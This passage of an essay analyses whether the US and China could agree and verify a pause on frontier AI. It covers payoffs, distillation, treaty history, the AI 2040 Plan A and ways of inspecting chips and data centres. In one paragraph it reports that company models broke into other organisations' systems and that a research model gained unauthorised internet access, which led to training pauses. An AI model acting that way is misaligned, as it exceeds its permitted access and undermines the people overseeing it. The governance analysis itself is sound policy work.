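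If Chan is right, the payoffs for China are less extreme. Racing alone might be worth 6 instead of 8, because a lead doesn't last, and pausing alone might be worth 3 instead of 1. A joint pause would then be stable if the chance of catastrophe were above 10%, instead of 20%. At 30%, Beijing would need to be only one-third sure that Washington would comply.

A country that expects to catch up may see little reason to negotiate. It can let the leading country pay for expensive experiments, then copy what works. A joint pause would leave it with less to copy. If Chinese leaders put the chance of catastrophe below 5%, they would prefer to keep racing anyway.

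Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argues that AGI is already a top priority for the Party. He cites city and provincial programmes, an AGI institute that the Beijing city government and the science ministry set up in 2020, and Wu's statement that AGI is certain and superintelligence is the ultimate goal. Johnson treats frontier research and wide adoption as two parts of one strategy.

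Johnson's evidence clearly shows that Chinese governments pay for research on AGI, but it is weaker on how much the national leadership cares about reaching AGI first. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, which would describe an ordinary chatbot. Xi did not use the term in his 2018 speech, and Johnson infers the ambition from Xi's call for breakthroughs in basic research. Wu speaks for a company that sells AI. Chan is probably more accurate for now in saying that China's technology executives talk about AGI while its policymakers mostly talk about the economy.

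The leadership could change its mind, because catching up gets much harder if AI speeds up its own development. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought in which the first country to automate AI research pulls further ahead every month and eventually gains enough military power to disarm its rivals. A lead in electric cars never grew by itself in this way. If racing alone were worth 20 instead of 8, a joint pause would be stable only when the chance of catastrophe was above 80%. Officials who accept TC260's warning that AI is already accelerating itself should be less confident that China can catch up later. But they should also worry more about losing control, so it is hard to say whether they would become keener on a pause.

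### Fear of China in the United States

In Washington, fear of losing to China has become a standard argument against restraining AI development. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this fear to three ideas that spread among officials after ChatGPT appeared: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI.

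"We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, 2026, "because the Chinese won't pause." In the game, this amounts to setting the chance of Chinese compliance at zero, which makes racing the right choice however dangerous it is. But his claim is a prediction about Beijing that nobody has tested with an offer. The Center for American Progress notes that Chinese cooperation might or might not change his calculation.

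Some Americans want to race for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that if the United States were far enough ahead, it could use some of that lead to make AI safe and then offer China a deal from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this plan depends on China not attacking first and on the American government choosing safety over a bigger lead. They also point out that the United States might lose the race.

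Fear of falling behind China has not stopped the US government from imposing some restraints on American AI companies. In 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, and it had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. It exempted Chinese open-weight models from its secret licensing system, so American developers faced tighter rules than their Chinese rivals. But these measures only restricted the release of models, and companies remained free to train new ones.

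### Is there really a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, says the idea that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Technology companies have an interest in promoting it. OpenAI has warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake America by 2030, and companies have used the threat to ask for more energy infrastructure and fewer state regulations.

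Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't seem to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China. This evidence has weakened since China restricted travel by AI staff and both governments moved to tighten export controls.

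The United States and China are clearly in a commercial race, and each government supports its own companies. The dispute is about whether both are also racing for a decisive military advantage. Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that China is, and his doubts seem justified. Even he considers it plausible that the leader could at some point make its advantage permanent. But if Washington speeds up because it wrongly believes Beijing is racing, Beijing may conclude that it has to race too.

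Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that the companies' speed does not show that going fast is good for them. In the game, a country that underestimates the chance of catastrophe races for a prize worth less than it thinks.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that fear of the rival leads governments on both sides to weaken their safety rules. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives voted to block state regulation of AI for ten years. Supporters warned that America would lose to China without the measure, but it did not become law. China's softening of its generative AI rules in 2023 partly fits this pattern. Abiri also cites research suggesting that Beijing used its crackdown on internet platforms to push them towards core technologies such as AI.

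Abiri thinks governments are giving up safety for very little, because rivals quickly copy whatever a country gains by deregulating. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Such percentages are a poor measure, but the gap is also short in months. A short lead could still matter a great deal if AI began to improve itself during those months.

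### What companies do alone

Several American companies say AI development is moving too fast, but each can slow only its own work. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company that stops while the others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Investors add to the pressure. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing over the 11 months to August 2026, and the company needs rapid growth to pay for it.

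OpenAI and Anthropic both briefly paused training on new models in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems, then largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says frontier training now runs without live internet access and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

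OpenAI took these pauses voluntarily. But each followed a specific fault in the company's own systems, and OpenAI could restart once it had fixed it, whatever its competitors were doing. Stopping also protected the company from lawsuits and further embarrassment. The pause in the two-country game is much harder because it would have to continue until researchers could control far more capable models, and nobody knows how long that would take.

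OpenAI could also tolerate losing 11 days because it was already at the front. Moonshot and Zhipu are behind and need new models to raise money, so a voluntary pause would be riskier for them. No Chinese developer is known to have announced one.

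## Would China use a pause to catch up?

If American companies stopped training frontier models for a year and Chinese companies didn't, the Chinese companies would probably catch up or come close. They would gain much less from a pause that covered both countries, even if some of them cheated. American politicians who warn about China catching up rarely say which kind of pause they mean.

### The argument at its strongest

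In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose the race to China if Congress rushed AI safeguards into law, according to CBS News. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. President Trump wrote that only China was happy about the warnings over AI, and that whoever wins AI wins.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes a more careful version of the argument. He does want companies to slow down, but by no more than the American lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. Amodei thinks projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would take safety risks that American companies are working to prevent. Even if nothing went wrong, he says, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

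Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. China would not stop when others did.
2. An authoritarian state can hide a breach better than a democracy can.
3. The time gained would be enough for China to close the gap.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger a pause would reduce.

China could catch up either by openly continuing development or by cheating, so the argument requires only one of these. The economics blog Noahpinion distinguishes people who fear a superintelligence under Chinese control more than superintelligence itself from people who think slowing down is futile because China would build it anyway. The second group can object to a pause without believing that a Chinese lead would be especially bad.

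### Would China stop if others did?

The history of nuclear testing somewhat supports the claim that China would carry on. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. China, which was far behind both, carried out seven more tests while it developed smaller, more modern warheads. It announced a halt in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September.

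But France, a democracy, did much the same. It suspended nuclear testing in 1992, then ran six more tests in 1995 and 1996 before signing the test ban treaty. China and France had both tested far less than the United States and wanted to finish their work before accepting a ban. Being behind seems to explain their behaviour better than their political systems do.

China has apparently kept its promise since, though in February 2026 the US government accused it of conducting a small secret test in June 2020. China denied this, and the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network could not confirm the test. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, so both are observing a ban that is not legally in force.

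China's early record on arms exports was worse. In 1993, the United States imposed sanctions over Chinese shipments of missile technology to Pakistan, although China had promised the year before to follow international export guidelines. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but a state-owned company later sold about 5,000 specialised magnets to a Pakistani laboratory that enriched uranium for weapons. The US government found no proof that China's leaders had approved the sale. In 1996, China promised not to help nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors. Its exports became more restrained, though it kept building reactors in Pakistan over other countries' objections.

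China has been least willing to limit its own nuclear arsenal. In 2019 and 2020, it refused to join American and Russian arms talks because both countries had many times more warheads than it did. China had about 600 warheads by 2025, roughly twice as many as in 2020.

This record suggests that China would be more likely to reject a pause, or delay it to finish a few training runs, than to sign one and immediately cheat. China is much closer to the frontier in AI than it was in nuclear weapons, so it would have less catching up to do before agreeing.

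The United States could test China's willingness to slow down by stopping first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). American companies would pause AI research and development to show China that they were serious, and the US government would then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race. A three-month pause would shorten the US lead by at most about three months. China could drag out the talks, so the offer would need a deadline.

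### Can an authoritarian state hide a breach better?

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest evidence that a country can publicly support a ban while secretly breaking it. The Soviet Union was one of the main sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, the ban that took effect in 1975. At about the same time, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people.

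In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence was suspicious, but Western governments learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. A free press would probably have exposed it much sooner.

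However, the convention gave nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let American inspectors visit Soviet bases and watch the Soviets destroy missiles. By 1991 the same Soviet government had destroyed all 1,846 missiles the treaty covered, while Biopreparat was still operating. The United States later accused Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned, but by then the inspections had ended. Inspections were not the only difference between the two treaties, since missiles are easier to count than germs.

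Democracies have concealed breaches too. In the 1920s, Germany's Weimar Republic secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, violating the Treaty of Versailles. After a German magazine reported on secret rearmament in 1929, a court sentenced its editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to prison. In 2000, South Korean scientists enriched a tiny amount of uranium without telling international inspectors, and their government admitted it only in 2004, after accepting stricter inspections.

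More often, democracies leave agreements openly. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. In 2018 it left the nuclear deal with Iran, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. It left the missile treaty with Russia in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, in 2020. An open withdrawal typically gives the other side six months' warning, but the American lead in AI is only about that long. Chinese negotiators may reasonably worry more about the next American president than about a secret American laboratory.

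China would have some advantages in hiding a training run. Chinese newspapers could not report on the run, and officials already control whether leading AI staff travel abroad. An American company would have more trouble keeping its employees quiet. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that it and OpenAI were racing to build something that could destroy humanity, and soon gave interviews on national news. A Chinese engineer who publicly warned about a secret state project could expect to go to prison.

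China's authoritarian government could probably hide a breach more easily than America's if the agreement relied on trust, but that advantage would shrink if foreign inspectors had access to data centres. A training run in either country needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power, and inspectors could look for both. American companies also have more practice at keeping powerful models private, while Chinese companies tend to publish theirs quickly.

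### How much time would a pause give China?

scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The usual estimates measure the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Epoch AI puts it at seven months on average. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese companies will need to reach today's American level, which is more directly relevant to whether they could catch up during a pause. This gap could be longer, because they would have to make the same progress with less compute.

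Suppose the United States is seven months ahead when a pause begins. The table shows where China would be when the pause ended, measured in months of progress at the American pace before the pause. The slower speeds are guesses.

| | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the US pauses, and China keeps up the American pace | 1 behind | 5 ahead | 17 ahead |
| Only the US pauses, and China slows to half pace once it draws level | 1 behind | 2.5 ahead | 8.5 ahead |
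| Only the US pauses, and China moves at half pace throughout | 4 behind | 1 behind | 5 ahead |
| Both pause, but China secretly continues at a quarter of the pace | 5.5 behind | 4 behind | 1 behind |
| Both pause and comply | 7 behind | 7 behind | 7 behind |

A two-year American pause would therefore let China overtake the United States under any of these assumptions, but a six-month pause would not. A joint pause would protect most of the American lead for at least a year even if China cheated, because a secret programme would have to use fewer chips and people. However, if AI began to speed up its own development, even a small secret programme could gain ground much faster.

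The middle rows matter most for an American pause, since Chinese companies follow American ones closely. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. They copy methods that American companies have shown to work, and can wait a few months to buy the same training data for much less. They can also train on the outputs of American models. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies could keep copying the existing models until they caught up, but after that they would have to develop new methods themselves.

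A slowdown would shrink the American lead less than a full pause would. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk, and the estimate of a 13-month lead without distillation is based on that ratio. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling added equally to the lead, each would add a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their compute, they would lose roughly that much of their lead and still have eight times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. Holding back releases could reduce the lead even less. If an American company kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it.

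The measures companies have taken are smaller still. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next main training run will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model for AI research. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

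These measures would delay the United States by much less than its lead over China, but Lifland doesn't think they would make AI safe. He believes that would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the lead. If he is right, the United States could slow down briefly on its own and stay ahead, but it would need China's agreement to slow down for long enough to make AI safe.

### How much do Chinese companies copy?

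Distillation has become more valuable as American companies have shifted toward reinforcement learning. This and related methods now take up more than half of their compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. These methods reward a model for solving hard problems by trial and error, and a rival that collects the finished solutions can skip most of the computation needed to find them. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

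Chinese companies also seem to have copied from Anthropic's Claude on a large scale. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. Those figures came from Anthropic, which by September was alleging that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months.

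CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites an estimate that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Even a third of that would be 8 to 21 times as much text as DeepSeek is thought to have used in one important stage of training R1. MiniMax alone accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

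Chinese researchers describe distillation openly. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) found that they particularly want American models' step-by-step reasoning. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

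Nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and algorithms. Saif Khan, an analyst in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. CNAS says that to measure the effect properly, researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the copied data. This would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that Chinese companies keep private.

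America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady lag is evidence of copying, since a new Chinese model tends to appear a few months after each American one. But a constant shortage of compute could also produce this pattern. ByteDance's experience suggests that distillation plays a smaller role. The company has banned its engineers from distilling closed models since 2023, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, yet in March 2026 it had the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena. In July, its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly extended the ban to every model from outside the company. He accepted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, but thought copying could never take it past the leader.

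Even without distillation, Chinese companies would keep some of the benefits of following. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Knowing that something is possible helps other researchers decide where to put their effort. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. During an American pause, Chinese companies would have to choose new research directions themselves and pay for the ones that fail.

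American companies have recently made copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap could grow to nine months. But the United States restricted Chinese access to foreign data centres at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any change. Distillers can still copy the actions a model takes when it writes software, because customers have to be able to see them.

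China would probably slow down if American companies stopped, but would not stop. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, although many work in the United States. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that China had shown it could close the gap quickly even if American companies pulled ahead again. That is a good reason to doubt that China would stay behind through a long American pause.

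### Would a Chinese lead be worse than the danger?

This premise is a value judgement as well as a prediction. Suppose a pause would reduce the chance that AI kills or disempowers everyone by 10 percentage points. Someone who thinks Chinese domination would be half as bad as that outcome should support the pause unless it raised the chance of Chinese domination by more than 20 points. If they think the two would be equally bad, the limit falls to 10 points. If they think Chinese domination would be only a tenth as bad, they should support the pause however much it raised the chance of Chinese domination.

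Those who most fear a Chinese lead expect it to be permanent. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that authoritarian governments could use superintelligence to conquer the world and completely control their own people. CNAS argues in *Red Lines* that the most serious dangers of Chinese AI come from the political system that builds it, which already uses AI for surveillance and censorship. These fears are reasonable, because a government that imprisons its critics would be hard to remove if it no longer needed soldiers and police to cooperate.

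But CNAS also says that Chinese AI threatens the United States whether or not American models are better, since a system that can attack a power grid is dangerous even if it is a year behind.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei never explains how a better model leads to military domination. A country also needs factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers to use AI-driven drones. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI might escape human control while assuming that it would obey whichever government built it. Cruz's remark has the same problem, because a killer robot that nobody controls is dangerous even if it was built in America.

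Trying to stay far ahead could also cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or attack American interests before the advantage became lasting. Abiri adds that a race without safeguards could spread the ability to make biological weapons to many more people, which would harm the winner too. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* disputes the idea that whoever gets to AGI first wins.

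Losing control of AI and letting China take the lead are both serious dangers, and nobody can measure either well. The argument against a pause is strongest for someone who thinks the risk of losing control is small and a Chinese lead would last. It is much weaker for someone who, like Amodei, expects dangerous AI soon.

### The Chinese version of the argument

Chinese critics such as Alibaba's Zhang Xuanming fear that a pause would keep China in second place. According to Qi, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead naturally wants everyone else to slow down.

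In his essay, Amodei called the three to five years in which he hoped to widen the American lead "the window when AI becomes geopolitically most important", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*. A Chinese reader could fairly conclude that he wanted China to be weakest during that period.

Chinese critics can also point to the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023 to promote safety research. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that three of these companies had begun using it to share information about Chinese distillation of their models. An article from Fudan University noted that this had never been part of the forum's stated agenda. The companies had a legitimate interest in enforcing their terms of service, but Chinese officials may now suspect that any joint safety body would also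 be used against Chinese companies.

The suspicion has a long history. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, China called the treaty a fraud designed to protect their monopoly. China was partly right about American motives. President Kennedy had told his negotiator to find out whether the Soviet Union would help stop China's bomb programme or accept American action against it. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

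Some Chinese critics go further and say the safety warnings are a sales technique. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, told Global Times that AI companies raise their valuations and keep out competitors by making AI seem dangerous. Noahpinion argues the opposite, that the executives must be sincere because a slowdown would let smaller rivals catch up. But Amodei has also asked for restrictions that would hold back his Chinese competitors, which weakens that argument.

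China has the most reason to fear being locked in second place if the United States keeps its chip controls during a pause, and less reason if both countries are allowed to train models up to the same level.

### What the two arguments have in common

| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Who would keep going? | China | American companies |
| What is the request to slow down really for? | Beijing would agree only to gain time | Washington wants to stay ahead |
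| What would a pause do to the gap? | Close it | Freeze or widen it |
| Why would that be so bad? | China could dominate democracies | The United States could hold China down |

Both arguments assume that the other side would act in bad faith and that a lead in AI can become lasting power. They also focus more on who builds the most powerful AI than on whether anyone could control it. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told Global Times that Americans assume other countries would do to them what they would do to others. Chinese commentators who think no American company would ever slow down make the same assumption.

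The two sides disagree about whether a pause would close the gap or freeze it, mostly because they have different pauses in mind. Americans who worry about China catching up usually imagine that only the United States stops. Chinese critics usually imagine that both countries stop while American chip controls stay in place. Each side could be right about the pause it describes.

### Would China leave once it could make its own chips?

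Another version of the American argument is that China would comply at first and leave later. While Chinese companies need foreign chips, Beijing has a reason to keep an agreement that gives it access to them. Once China could make enough good chips itself, it would lose little by breaking the agreement. Countries have left treaties for similar reasons. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when it wanted weapons the treaty banned.

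China seems to be years from that point. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never* reports that Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei's chips will provide 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic supports chip controls, so it had reason to choose a figure that makes them look effective. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production, and plans to follow closely behind American AI until then.

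However, China could break a pause without matching Nvidia. Huawei's chips are slower, but its planned output for 2026 would be more than enough for one very large training run. Access to American chips may also be a weaker incentive than the argument assumes, since Beijing has been holding up imports of Nvidia chips to help its own manufacturers.

If countries that are self-sufficient in chips break agreements, China should expect the United States to break this one first, because it already has all the chips it needs. But a country that can make its own chips still has reasons to comply, such as fear of losing control of AI or of restarting a race it might lose.

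A pause of a year or two would probably end before China became self-sufficient in chips. A 20-year halt like the one ControlAI proposes would have to keep working after China no longer needed foreign chips. By then, sales records from Nvidia and other foreign suppliers would no longer be much use for estimating how many chips China had.

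## What terms could make a pause hold on both sides?

A joint pause would have a fair chance of holding for a year or two if each country let foreign inspectors into its large data centres and could restart quickly if the other cheated. After that, the growing number of chips would make a secret project faster, so a longer pause would also need limits on chips. Beijing would probably want more chips in return for signing, which would make the problem worse.

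### Three proposals

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It describes a future in which the United States and China avoid a race to superintelligence. The group calls this course Plan A and recommends it but does not predict it. The group puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which summarises an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo.

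Under Plan A, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029. Each declares its AI chips, and all new training runs stop while negotiators work out the rules. Training then resumes in inspected data centres, under a capability limit that the countries raise together. In 2035, they pause at AI that matches the best human experts in every field, and use it to learn how to control anything stronger before development restarts in 2040.

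On China's side, Alibaba and DeepSeek would have to publish their training methods and let American auditors into their data centres, and SMIC could send AI chips only to licensed buyers. *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, also advises against releasing the weights of frontier models, because a secret project could use them. Chinese companies would have to give up a practice that has won them much of their foreign following.

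Under the oddest term, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each could quickly move against the other's if the agreement collapsed. Without this arrangement, the chips both countries had added during the agreement would make the race after a collapse even faster. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a critic who can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres.

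ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposes a 20-year halt that relies on politically independent regulators, along with restrictions on AI that improves itself. Governments would license large training runs, and cloud companies would check their customers' identities and install ways to shut down computing. The proposal doesn't address the risk of a government breaking the treaty until its second phase, after the moratorium has begun.

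*Who Can Say No?* is much more modest and doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three stages:

1. A company publishes who has the power to stop its work, and how long it takes to build a model compared with checking it.
2. A contract gives an outsider the power to stop the company.
3. A law makes these arrangements permanent.

Moonshot could complete the first stage alone, without revealing anything technical. The second stage would be harder in China, because the outsider must be independent of the company. The Cyberspace Administration of China is independent of Moonshot but not of the Communist Party, so Americans might not trust it. Still, a pause would be easier to enforce if every developer had already named the person who could stop a training run.

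### How inspections would work

Inspectors would begin with the data centres that each government declared, and then look for any it had left out.

**Declaring compute.** Each government would list its large data centres, their owners, and the number and type of chips in each. Kokotajlo's group estimates that about 99% of the world's AI computing power is in data centres large enough to declare.

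**Counting chips.** Inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that this could start immediately if inspectors had access. They could compare their counts with sales records from Nvidia and Huawei, while other inspectors watched the factories that make new chips.

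**Auditing use.** Foreign inspectors could check job records against network traffic and power use, as Chinese inspectors would in a domestic halt, but they would use their own power sensors and devices on the cables. Chips could also report their location or use automatically, but Beijing would be suspicious of foreign chips that did. In 2025, China's internet regulator, the CAC, questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in a chip it sold to China. Nvidia denied there were any.

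An agreement could require companies to train large models only at inspected sites. This would make the inspectors' job much easier, because any large undeclared cluster would be a violation, whatever it was used for.

Kokotajlo's group estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. *Introducing Plan A* says the technology would take one or two years to prepare. Friedman is less hopeful in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* because, by the group's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet and some of the core work has not started or is behind schedule. If a pause began in 2027, inspectors would probably have to rely on chip counts, cameras and electricity meters.

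### What inspectors could miss in China

| Question | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips are at a declared site? | The chips themselves and sales records | Very little |
| What are the chips doing? | Network traffic, power use and job records | Training that looks like serving customers |
| Are there undeclared sites? | Satellite images, electricity records and factory output | Smuggled chips, especially at military sites |
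| Has anyone found a better training method? | Published research and interviews | Ideas that researchers keep to themselves |

Undeclared sites are the biggest problem, because inspectors can never prove that none exist. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could secretly divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it started a year before the agreement, according to a passage quoted under *Additional research for Plan A*. China has only about 5–14% of the world total today, so diverting 1.4% would mean hiding 10–28% of its own computing power. *Introducing Plan A* treats a similar figure as a share of China's own chips, which makes the danger look much smaller.

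By 2029, the hidden chips could match about 1.5 million H100s, 50 times as many as it takes to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 97 days. The AI Futures Project still gives a secret project less than a 10% chance of success, partly because the open projects would have far more chips and keep improving. That reasoning is weaker under a full pause, because a secret project would only have to overtake rivals that had stopped.

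China could not easily avoid inspection by spreading a training run over many small sites. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest run of this kind so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

Interviews with engineers could reveal things that meters don't, but China's counter-espionage law would make it risky for Chinese engineers to speak openly to foreigners. A treaty would have to protect them, and they might not trust that protection.

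Both governments would want to keep inspectors out of military sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the conflict between transparency and security among the main obstacles to checking an AI agreement. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. If China demanded the same right over military data centres, Washington could hardly call that unreasonable, but each exempted site could be used to hide a training run.

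### Missile factories and nuclear reactors

Inspectors can check a sensitive site without seeing everything inside, as they did under the 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries exchanged lists of missiles and bases and checked the lists in person. After that, they could initially make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year. American inspectors spent 13 years outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

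The Votkinsk factory still made a permitted missile that looked partly like a banned one. The Americans installed an X-ray scanner at the gate to tell the two apart without entering the factory. Inspectors at a data centre would similarly have to distinguish permitted computing from banned training. They could count chips at the gate, but that check would miss a finished model sent out over a network cable.

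China has some experience with foreign nuclear inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes the usual method, in which countries declare their nuclear material and inspectors measure it, check the layout of facilities and keep them under surveillance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets China keep its nuclear weapons, so China accepts inspections voluntarily. Since 1989, it has offered the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of civilian facilities to choose from. The agency has inspected a power reactor, a research reactor and a uranium enrichment plant.

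These inspections show that Chinese officials can work with foreign inspectors, even at an enrichment plant. But the inspections do not limit China's weapons, and China can withdraw a facility from inspection. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are a closer match for a pause, because the convention bans chemical weapons for every member. China has accepted hundreds of these inspections. But no country has ever used its right under the convention to demand a surprise inspection of a suspected violator, so nobody knows how China would respond to one.

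### How long would a secret project need?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how much time a country would have to respond to a secret project. Suppose the United States is six months ahead when both countries pause, and China then secretly resumes. In the model, China advances through its own research and by copying American methods. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as China approaches the frozen American frontier. If China's own research continues at a steady speed, it catches up in:

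T = ln(1 + u)/δ months

δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is how many times faster copying is at the start than China's own research. If δ is 13.2% and u is 3.9, China needs 12 months to erase a six-month lead.

But Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. Four times as much compute makes research twice as fast, so research speed doubles each year. A secret project that starts later therefore needs less time to catch up, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

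Gan then asks whether each government would be willing to pay for enough monitoring. A pause is worth 2.5 to each country if both comply, while racing is worth 1. A successful secret project is worth 3.2 to the cheat, but if the other country finds it in time, that country restarts and both get 1. Cheating stops paying once the chance of discovery in time, p, is high enough:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5, so p must be at least 32%

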